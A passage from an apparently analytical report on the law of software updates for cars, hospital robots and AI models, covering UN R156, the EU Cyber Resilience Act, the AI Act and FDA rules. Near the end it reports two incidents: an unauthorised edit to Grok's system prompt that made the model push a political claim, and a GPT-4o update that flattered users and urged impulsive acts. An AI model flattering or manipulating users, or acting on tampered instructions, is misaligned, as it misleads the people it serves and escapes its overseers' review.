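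An RXSWIN links these records to a particular car. It identifies the software relevant to one approval, and the X stands for the number of the UN regulation. The identifier for steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79, is R79SWIN. The maker keeps a register of the software versions and hashes for each identifier. An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port, read the identifier and look it up.

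The RXSWIN identifier has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run different software versions, as long as the difference doesn't affect the approval. The maker must protect the identifier against tampering, because an intruder who could edit it could make altered software look approved.

Under R156, the manufacturer decides how to engineer its updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089, a 2023 standard on software update engineering for road vehicles, as the closest match to R156. The standard sets requirements for the company, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign, which is the whole process of getting one update into the right vehicles.

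### A brake update from start to finish

The invented carmaker with 200,000 cars of one type on the road learns that the brakes can release too early after a car stops on a hill, so the car rolls back. Its records show that 140,000 of the cars have the faulty software. The other 60,000 have a newer brake controller and don't need the update.

Of the 140,000 target cars, 5,000 haven't been online for six months. A garage may have fitted the newer controller to some of them since then, so their last known configuration could be wrong. R156 requires the car to check that the preconditions for an update are met, and here the car should read its controller's part number before installing anything.

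Next, the engineers list what else depends on the brake controller. Stability control and automatic emergency braking both send it commands. If the new software holds brake pressure half a second longer, the engineers have to test whether the car still pulls away normally after an emergency stop.

The brakes are a type-approved system, so the maker must decide whether the original test results still cover the car. If the fix changes only how the brakes release once the car has stopped, the measured stopping distances probably still hold, and the maker records why and proceeds with the update. If the fix also changes how quickly pressure builds up, the old measurements no longer apply, so the maker needs new tests and an extension of the approval, and the brake identifier changes.

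Testing may take the longest. Liu and colleagues write that updates to car controllers often need months of re-validation under the industry's safety standards. During those months, the maker can warn owners to use the parking brake on hills.

The maker signs the finished update and sends it out. For wireless updates, Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the full English text, lists further requirements. Before installation, the maker must be able to tell the user:

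- what the update is for;
- what it changes in the car;
- how long it will take;
- which functions won't work in the meantime;
- what the user can do to help it install safely.

R156 does not require the user's consent to an update. Its definition of a user also includes a fleet manager's staff, so the operator of a driverless taxi can receive the update notice.

The car also needs enough battery charge to finish the update and to restore the old version if the update fails. Suppose installation takes 20 minutes, restoration takes another 20, and the electronics draw 15 amps. A successful update uses 5 ampere-hours, and a failed one uses 10. If the car has only 8 ampere-hours to spare, the update must wait, even though it would probably succeed.

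The maker must use technical means to prevent anyone from driving while the brake controller is updating, so a warning on the screen is not enough. For example, the car could stay locked in park until the installation ends. If an update requires skilled work afterwards, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may go ahead only when someone with that skill is present or in control of the process.

If the installation fails or the power cuts out, the car must either restore its previous software version or enter a safe state. For the brakes, restoring the old version is better, because brakes that sometimes release too early on a hill are still far safer than no brakes. If neither version starts, the safe state is to keep the car parked and prevent it from moving.

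Finally, the car shows the user whether the update worked and what has changed, and the maker updates its register. R156 does not require a staged rollout or any monitoring of how the cars behave with the new software.

### Making the identifier compulsory

Under the original R156, a maker could leave RXSWINs off the car if it declared the software versions to the authority instead. In November 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a revision, the 01 series of amendments, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) describes the revision's purpose as introducing requirements for using RXSWINs. As with R185, treaty members have six months to object to such a revision.

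A 2026 paper from the UN discussions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives a strict interpretation of the revision. Under this interpretation, every approval that a maker assesses for an update needs its own RXSWIN before the maker updates registered cars, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. For the brake update, this could mean separate identifiers for the brakes, steering and emergency braking. An inspector could then check each one separately, whereas a single software version for the whole car would show little about which approvals still hold.

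The revised certificates must also name the series they were issued under. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) explains that a maker may have to change its management system to meet the new requirements, and an old certificate doesn't prove that it has.

In April 2026, the UN's cyber security and software group proposed a new version of the interpretation document, which explains what evidence an authority should expect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes it as non-mandatory guidance that follows the 01 series and refers to ISO 24089. The guidance covers updates after registration, including how makers assess their effect on compliance and how they notify users. It could make audits more consistent across countries, but strict and lenient authorities may still accept different evidence.

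A harder problem is that approval law deals mainly with new cars. When production of a model ends, the maker reports this and the approval is normally closed to further changes. If a model discontinued in 2030 needs a brake fix in 2035 that affects its approval, there may be no open approval to extend. A May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend 13 UN regulations so that makers can still get extensions for updates to registered cars. It would also let an approval distinguish software for cars already on the road from software for new ones.

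OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted that RXSWIN provisions in each regulation would add much. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports OICA's concern that they could create a circular reference, with each regulation pointing to R156 and R156 pointing back. The proposal was still under discussion in September 2026. Lawyers can fix a circular reference by redrafting, so it is a less serious problem than a car that nobody can legally update, which endangers its driver.

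### When the genuine update is the fault

FCA sent the Jeep update on Friday 10 October 2025. Owners soon reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The update changed the software in the telematics box, which handles the car's data connection. Incomplete communication between that box and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset, and if this happened while the car was moving, it lost drive power without warning.

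NHTSA phoned FCA on Tuesday 14 October to say it had received more than 200 complaints. FCA opened an investigation that day and decided two days later that the cars had a safety defect. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

The United States doesn't apply R156, but the regulation requires the maker to identify which systems depend on the one it is updating, and that step should have caught this fault. Once engineers have identified the link between the telematics box and the hybrid processor, the obvious test is to run both together in a moving car. Without that step, an engineer could easily treat a telematics update as harmless, because the box doesn't drive the wheels. The recall report does not describe FCA's tests, so the engineers may have overlooked the link or tested it without triggering the fault.

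R156 requires restoration only when an update fails or is interrupted, so it would not have helped with the Jeep Wrangler 4xe update, which installed successfully. Going back to the old version did fix the cars, according to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes*. A maker should therefore keep the old version available for some weeks after the new one starts properly.

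A staged rollout would have limited the damage, but it might not have revealed the cause. By 15 October, FCA had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, or about one for every 100 recalled cars, though some records may describe the same car. If FCA had started with 240 cars, it might have received two or three reports over the same few days, which a support desk could easily dismiss. If the cars had automatically reported every processor reset to the back end, the pattern would have been much easier to notice.

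The other failure involved CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that watches a computer for signs of an attack and receives frequent files of new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these files put more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input fields in a new type of rule and the 20 values the sensor supplied. The program that checked files before release was also written for 21 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor did not need to check it. The July file required a specific value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash the computer.

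This was a compatibility failure, and R156 requires the maker to confirm that an update is compatible with the configuration of the target machines. Installing the file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have revealed the problem. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the company released the file based on tests in March, trust in its checking program and the success of earlier files. R156 requires confirmation that each update has passed its tests, so an earlier file's success wouldn't count.

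CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again before they could download the correction, and staff had to delete the file by hand. Because a machine can't download a fix if it can't start, R156 requires that it can be restored or put into a safe state without help from the back end.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike began sending rule files to successive groups of computers before general release and gave customers some control over when they arrive, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Customers could already delay sensor program updates, but not rule files, because those contained data instead of code. A robot maker could make the same mistake by exempting new weights or a changed speed limit from its update controls. R156's broad definition of software makes such an exemption harder to justify.

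The definition may still not cover changes made on the maker's servers. FCA's temporary fix for the Jeeps was an update to a "backend policy". If such a change sends no new software to the car, R156 may not apply, even though the change can alter how the car behaves just as quickly.

### Approving a change before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance, because reviewing every update from scratch works poorly when a maker retrains its neural network each month. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

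The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the planned changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on images from two named new scanners. It can release the retrained version under the plan only if that version finds at least 94% of the strokes in a fixed test set that nobody has used for training. Detecting tumours as well would be a different use, so the company would need to submit a new application.

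The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Before sale, a system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs another one after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

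| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the planned changes | The FDA | An independent body for some systems, the provider itself for others |
| What the maker writes down | The changes, the test method with pass marks, the risks | The changes and how the system will stay compliant |
| What happens outside the plan | Often a new application | A new assessment if the change is substantial |

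The EU rule is more flexible, but it gives a lot of freedom to providers that assess their own systems. Such a provider can list "periodic retraining to improve performance" as a planned change, and no outsider may read that phrase until something goes wrong. The FDA's plan is more demanding. Its greatest strength is that the company has to choose its pass mark before it knows how the new network will score, so it can't lower the mark afterwards to fit a disappointing result.

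Under both approaches, approval covers a procedure, and nobody outside the company has to test the network it produces. A pass mark for the overall score can also hide negative flips, which are cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, so the plan should limit their number.

R156 has no such route for cars, though the AI management system the Netherlands has proposed would be a step toward one. If the UN adopts something like it, the FDA's fixed pass marks would be worth copying, because authorities could then check a result as well as a process.

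### A thousand robots, a thousand networks

An RXSWIN works because every car with a given update has the same software, so one register entry describes them all. If 1,000 hospital robots each adjust their own navigation network overnight, the result is 1,000 different networks, and the register contains none of their hashes.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governable Individuals* that version tags and weight hashes can't identify a robot that keeps learning, because they describe a fixed file that soon no longer exists. Permissions can also become outdated, because a robot gets them when it enters service, based on what it can do then, and it may later learn skills that nobody considered.

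One proposal is to identify the robot by a signed commitment instead of its weights. The commitment lists what the robot is for, what it may never do, which abilities and body it may have, and who may update it. A hash of this document serves as the robot's identity. The robot can learn freely within the commitment, but any expansion of its powers requires the operator's signature and changes the hash. A separate program checks the effect of each action the network proposes and blocks any action outside the commitment.

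In one example, a robot learns to grip a flexible glass shelf lower down, which is harmless. If it generalises this into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it is unsure, that gives it a new power, and the checking program should block the rule.

The scheme depends on that program recognising what an action will do. Qin and colleagues call this an open problem for open-ended actions, and they disclose that they built their example system. Even a perfect checker would not be enough for type approval, because a machine's behaviour could change within its permitted limits. A delivery robot could gradually learn to pass closer to patients while staying within its permitted speed and area. Its commitment and identity would remain the same, but the tests behind its approval would no longer reflect how it drives.

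The maker could instead save every robot's network each night. At 40 megabytes per network, 1,000 robots would produce about 15 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The saved copies would help investigators after an accident, but nobody could properly test the 365,000 networks saved each year.

For safety-critical functions, it seems better to keep the approved weights fixed between releases. The robots can still learn where beds usually stand or which lift is slow, and store this in a map outside the network. The version number then still identifies the weights correctly, and the maker can set separate limits on what the map may change. The robots lose some ability to adapt, but if one hits someone, an inspector can still tell which network it was running.

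### When the repair no longer fits

A maker can meet a duty to keep updating a machine only if the hardware has room for the updates. Suppose each delivery robot has 160 megabytes of storage for its navigation networks, and the current network takes up 40. The maker releases a better network of 100 megabytes, which fits beside the old one. The next network is also 100 megabytes, so it doesn't fit beside the one it replaces. The robot has to delete the working version before it installs the new one, and if the installation fails, it has no version to return to.

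Small controllers reach this limit much sooner. Most car controllers run their program directly from a kind of flash memory that they must erase in whole blocks before rewriting it. If the power fails during this process, the controller may not start again. Storing a second copy of the program reduces this risk, but Liu and colleagues point out that it significantly increases hardware costs.

The Patchlings system leaves the original program in place and adds small corrections in a reserved part of the memory. The program checks for corrections at points prepared in advance. On a car-grade test board, a correction delayed the program by less than 4 microseconds, and the firmware grew by 6 to 7%. Because each correction applies only to selected tasks, engineers should have less to re-test.

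This could shorten the wait for a brake fix considerably, but only for controllers that leave the factory with the prepared points. New corrections are stored after the old ones, so the reserved memory fills up. Liu and colleagues have tested the system on a board, not in cars.

Computing power sets another limit. If the robot's camera takes 20 pictures a second, the network has 50 milliseconds to process each one. A network that needs 100 milliseconds can process only every other picture, so the robot may detect a person 50 milliseconds later. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels only 5 centimetres, but a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought its self-driving software.

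A maker can shrink the new network for its older machines, but the smaller version is a different network and needs its own tests. With three generations of hardware, every release requires three networks, each with its own test results and entry in the register. The oldest generation usually has the fewest machines left, so the maker will want to stop supporting it first.

Some faults are in the chip itself. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw called checkm8 in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Because that code is read-only, Apple could not remove the flaw from phones it had already sold. An attacker needed to connect a cable to the phone, which limited the harm. The same requirement would protect a delivery robot less if it were left in a hospital corridor overnight, because it would be easier to reach than a phone in someone's pocket.

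A machine can also lose the connection it needs for updates. When the US operator AT&T switched off its 3G network in February 2022, older Nissans with 3G modems lost their connected services. Owners could still drive the cars, but Nissan could no longer reach the cars over the air.

R156 sets no minimum for spare memory or computing power and doesn't require a car to accept updates. But R155 obliges the maker to deal with new threats for as long as cars of the type are on the road. If a carmaker saves a few euros on memory in 2027, its cars may not have room for a security fix in 2040, and it may be able to protect those still on the road only by switching off their connection.

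## Which laws extend these duties to AI systems that are not cars?

UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 apply only to vehicles, so the maker of the hospital robots has no duties under them. In the EU, most of its duties come from *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The CRA covers hardware and software sold in the EU that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. This includes delivery robots, robot vacuums, factory arms and phone apps.

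### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

A maker's back end counts as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Robot 412 can't receive a nurse's order without the cloud service that relays it, so the maker has to secure both. The flaw that exposed DJI's vacuums was in a service of this kind. Software that runs remotely and that users merely access is not a covered product, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of official guidance.

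Approved vehicles and medical devices fall outside the CRA because other EU laws already set security requirements for them. EU vehicle approval requires compliance with R155, and the medical device regulations require makers to manage risks and take IT security measures. The CRA also excludes certified aviation products, marine equipment, products made only for defence, and identical spare parts.

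A robot that carries medicines isn't normally a medical device, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. If the maker added a function to detect signs of a stroke in patients the robot passes, it would probably become one. Medical device law would then apply to it instead of the CRA.

Most makers can assess their own products against the CRA. Stricter procedures apply to listed categories such as firewalls, smart door locks and internet-connected toys that talk or film. Delivery robots are not on the list, so a maker can sell them without anyone outside the company examining its processes. A carmaker, by contrast, needs an authority's certificate for its CSMS.

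### Attack surface and updates

The CRA requires products to have secure default settings and a limited attack surface, including their external interfaces. They must keep out unauthorised users and protect commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised. The CRA does not prescribe how to meet these requirements. The maker uses its own risk assessment to decide which ones apply, and must justify in writing any it leaves out.

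The maker must be able to fix flaws through security updates. Where applicable, these install automatically by default, and users can postpone them or opt out. The CRA's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, make an exception to this default for products in professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations. A hospital may well prefer to choose when its delivery robots update, since a restart halfway through a delivery could leave a ward without medicines.

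Security updates must be free, except where a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Where technically feasible, they must also be provided separately from feature updates, so that a hospital, for example, can install a security fix without a new function it doesn't want.

This separation is difficult for a neural network. Suppose researchers find a sticker pattern that makes the navigation network ignore people, and the maker retrains the network to resist it. The new weights fix the flaw but may also change how the robot drives past beds and trolleys. The maker can probably rely on the words "where technically feasible" to avoid separating the two changes, but the hospital then has to accept both or neither.

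Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. The maker should limit the reset to settings and data, because restoring the original firmware would also restore its flaws.

### The support period

During the support period, the maker must handle vulnerabilities effectively, including those in components from suppliers. The period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If hospitals normally keep delivery robots for ten years, five years of support is too short.

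The maker must record how it set the support period and tell buyers the month and year it ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. This helps a hospital that takes an old robot out of storage, but it doesn't require the maker to write new fixes after support ends.

The CRA requires a maker that is about to close to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. R155 has no such rule. But the CRA doesn't require anyone to take over the signing keys and servers, so the warning mainly gives hospitals time to disconnect or replace their robots.

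### Reporting within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. If the robots' maker learns that an intruder is using a flaw in the back end to steer robots, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours of finding out. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

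A stolen signing key would probably count as a severe incident, because it could let someone install malicious code. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

According to the European Commission's online summary, *Cyber Resilience Act*, makers report once through a shared platform. The report normally goes to both a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. This is much faster than R155's yearly reporting.

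However, the reporting period starts only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, or if a severe incident has occurred. The researcher who told SharkNinja about its vacuums had taken over only his own, so his report alone would not have started it. The CRA does require makers to fix such flaws "without delay", but that duty begins in December 2027 and sets no deadline in days. An authority would still have to judge whether SharkNinja's four and a half months were too long.

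A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Going by the dates in Article 71, the article on fines doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. If so, companies can't be fined under the CRA for breaking the reporting duty during its first 15 months. Even after that, small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

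The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026. MLex's *Manufacturers, software developers, others receive EU Cyber Resilience Act guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance covers subjects including reporting, support periods and substantial modifications. The guidance is not binding, but in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

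### Robots already in use

Most of the CRA applies only to products that reach the EU market from 11 December 2027 and to older products that undergo a "substantial modification" from that date. The reporting duty also covers older products that have not been modified, so the maker has to report an attack on a robot it sold in 2020.

A security update that leaves the robot's purpose unchanged is not a substantial modification. A feature update can be one if it changes the robot's purpose in a way the maker had not foreseen, or if it raises the cybersecurity risk. Version 8, which helps the robots with glass doors, would probably not be a substantial modification. A microphone function that sends visitors' questions to a language model probably would, because it gives attackers a new way into the robot.

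Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the March 2026 draft of the guidance. Under that draft, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever modified it becomes its manufacturer. A contractor that adds the voice function could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to stop adding features to old machines, but it doesn't discourage repairs.

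### Article 15 of the AI Act

The CRA deals with flaws that attackers can exploit. If the robot's navigation network fails to detect a trolley and nobody can exploit the mistake, that is a safety problem but not a vulnerability under the CRA. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is broader, requiring high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life.

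An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants, or because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. The provider must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system resilient to errors and faults, for example through backups. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.

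Article 15 of the EU AI Act also covers attacks that R155's Annex 5 leaves out. Where appropriate, providers need measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to mislead the model. The article doesn't set a minimum level of protection against any of these, so what providers must do depends largely on technical standards that are overdue.

A product that meets the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Both the product and the maker's processes must satisfy the CRA, and the maker's declaration of conformity must show that the protection reaches the level Article 15 requires. A certificate for the update system isn't enough if the maker ignores poisoned data. The maker must also show accuracy and robustness separately. Makers of medical AI can't use this route because the CRA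 doesn't cover their products.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to delay its high-risk duties, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

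The AI Act and the CRA also treat older designs differently. Each robot sold after the CRA's main date must comply, even if the model is years old. Under the AI Act, a company that sold one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company could therefore put a single unit on the market in July 2028 and sell thousands more afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

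### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA broadly interprets what counts as being able to connect, so a device with Bluetooth or a USB port can qualify. The section covers applications submitted since 29 March 2023.

An applicant must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after a medical device is sold, and a list of the device's software components. The applicant must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, which can include the servers that deliver updates, are secure.

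The update duty depends on how dangerous the flaw is. The maker must provide patches on a regular cycle that it can justify for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk. It must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. If a flaw lets an attacker change the dose on an infusion pump, for example, the maker can't wait for the next quarterly release to fix it.

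The FDA can refuse to clear a device whose application lacks this information, and failing to maintain the required security processes and patches is a prohibited act that can lead to court action. But Section 524B sets no minimum support period. It also doesn't apply to an older device until its maker submits a change that needs FDA review, so a hospital may use both pumps with these protections and pumps without them.

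In the United States, an ordinary delivery robot isn't a medical device, and no federal law like the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers it. California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features but doesn't set a support period.

### Machinery and safety software

Mobile robots count as machinery in the EU, so they fall under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a dangerous situation. They must also identify the software and data that the machine's safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption.

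The machine must show which safety-related software is installed, much as an RXSWIN lets an inspector look up a car's software. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, legitimate or not. A log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover the five years after each upload. After an accident, investigators could use the log to check whether someone had changed the wheel-motor controller's software the night before.

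Under the regulation, a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area around it, directly or through a camera. The maker's engineers could therefore use the supervisory function to drive a stuck robot out of a lift, but not to take over its deliveries.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't require makers to provide security updates. Its requirements apply when the machine is sold, so a robot that met them at that point can later become insecure without its maker breaking this law.

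### A baseline standard for AI security

None of these laws specifies in detail how to secure a model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles for doing so, from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Developers must provide security updates where possible and have a plan for cases where they can't. They must document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. These records can help them check later whether the data included a known poisoned source. Operators must tell users before updating a model, and must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems.

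Other provisions only recommend that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests, and that operators be able to restore a known good state. These are two of the most useful protections against a bad model update, but unfortunately a maker can skip them and still conform.

Under the standard, developers who supply model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes of those components. They don't have to sign the components, although a signature protects much better against tampering.

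The standard is voluntary. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), its catalogue entry at the Estonian standards body EVS, links it to no directive or regulation. Following the standard can help a maker organise its work, but doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that the maker has met Article 15 or the CRA.

### The rules side by side

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 15 | US section 524B | Machinery Regulation | ETSI standard |
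|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Most connected hardware and software | High-risk AI, but not directly in machinery or vehicles | Medical devices that can go online | Machines, including mobile robots | AI models and systems |
| Start | 11 December 2027, reporting since 11 September 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 29 March 2023 | 20 January 2027 | December 2025, voluntary |
| Updates | Free security updates without delay | No explicit duty, but the system must stay resilient | Regular patches, critical ones as soon as possible | No duty to provide them | Security updates where possible |
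| Remote access | Access controls, limited attack surface | Resistance to unauthorised changes | Reasonable assurance of security | No dangerous connections, limits on remote supervisors | Only necessary permissions |
| Duration | Expected use, normally at least five years | The system's whole life | No fixed period | No support period, five-year upload log | No fixed period |
| Reporting | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days under Article 73 | Separate FDA rules, usually 30 days for deaths and serious injuries | Immediately if a machine presents a risk | Notice to users of security updates |
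| Sanction | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Refused application, court action | National penalties, withdrawal or recall | None |

### The delivery robot under EU law

The robot's date of sale makes a surprising difference. The next table follows four robots of the same design.

| Robot sold in | Machinery rules on corrupted software | Duty to report attacks | CRA update and support duties | AI rules for machinery |
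|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | No | Yes | Only after a substantial modification | No |
| March 2027 | Yes | Yes | Only after a substantial modification | No |
| January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not yet |
| September 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the network is high-risk |

The last column is uncertain because the Digital Omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Article 15 no longer applies to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that machinery standards for AI don't exist yet, although the general safety requirements still apply. It is also unclear whether complying with the CRA will count towards the new machinery requirements as it does towards Article 15.

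The navigation network may not be high-risk under the amended AI Act. The Act treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which describes this network well. But the network is high-risk only if the machine also needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. If a separate laser scanner stops the robot, the maker could argue that the scanner performs the safety function and the network only chooses the route.

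The argument has some merit, but before accepting it, an authority should ask which obstacles the scanner can't detect, such as glass doors.

Some duties overlap. The CRA requires products to record security-related activity but lets the user opt out, while the Machinery Regulation requires evidence of changes to software. The maker can satisfy both by keeping a separate safety log that nobody can switch off. If an attack injures a patient, the maker may have to report it both under the CRA and to the machinery authority. The hospital may also have to report it under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services.

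Neither the CRA nor the Machinery Regulation expressly requires the robot to return to its old version if an update fails, as R156 requires of cars. They also don't require a staged rollout or a limit on negative flips. A maker can therefore sign and log an update properly but still send a badly trained network to all 1,000 robots on the same night. An authority that objects may have to rely on general safety requirements.

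### Cost and duplication

Makers object that several laws make them prove the same things repeatedly. Lawmakers partly agreed when they stopped the AI Act from applying directly to machinery, and they acknowledged in the amending law that the two sets of rules might overlap. The main reply, also in that law's recitals, is that the AI Act addresses risks that older product laws don't, such as unpredictable model behaviour. Companies can include these risks in their existing assessments instead of starting new ones.

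The objection is stronger for paperwork and reports than for engineering, because one well-designed update system can meet the requirements of all these laws. The simplification also means that machinery makers must now wait for requirements that nobody has written yet.

Another complaint was that small repairs could trigger a new assessment. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that raised this concern in April, reports in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the July guidance reduces the risk of disproportionate burdens from routine security fixes. The change should benefit users as well as makers, because a maker that fears a new assessment may postpone a repair.

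The total cost is harder to judge. In 2022 the Commission estimated that the CRA would cost makers up to about €29 billion and save companies roughly €180 to 290 billion a year in damage from incidents. The savings depend on how many attacks the law prevents, which nobody could know in advance, and the Commission was assessing its own proposal.

Makers also save money by not providing updates, while hospitals and patients bear the risk. New EU liability rules shift some of that risk back to makers. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a maker may have to compensate an injured person if missing security updates made the product unsafe, even if the maker was not at fault.

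Small makers have the strongest argument about cost, because the work of supporting a robot model depends little on how many units the maker has sold. If two engineers at €100,000 a year each maintain the software for ten years, support costs €2,000 per robot for a fleet of 1,000 but €40,000 per robot for a fleet of 50. A small maker might be tempted to claim that its robots last only five years. The authority can ask for the reasons behind that figure, and a hospital can compare it with the lifetime in the sales brochure.

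## Do the duties fit AI models that run in a data centre?

Suppose the maker of the hospital robots adds the voice function, and a language model in a data centre answers visitors' questions. The company that runs the model (the operator) can then change every robot's answers at once without sending the robots a file to check, and the hospital often can't refuse the change. The operator can even do this without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation).

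Three incidents from 2025 involved changes of this kind, and each went wrong at a different point.

### Someone rewrites Grok's instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Grok then posted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

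This was a failure of access control at the back end. A few lines of text were enough to change Grok's behaviour, without retraining the model or stealing its weights. xAI required someone to review such text, but its systems evidently accepted a prompt that nobody had reviewed. A careful maker can require signatures from two of three keyholders for update orders, and the same safeguard would work here. If the servers load only prompts that two people have signed, one person can't change Grok's prompt alone.

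xAI promised more checks against unreviewed edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, so whatever xAI did after February did not prevent a second case.

xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can comment on a change. Few car owners can see that much of their car's software. But readers can't confirm that the servers use the published prompt, and a published prompt can still be bad. The Decoder reports that the company later reversed other prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

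### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had authorised the update, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

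The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and launched the update.

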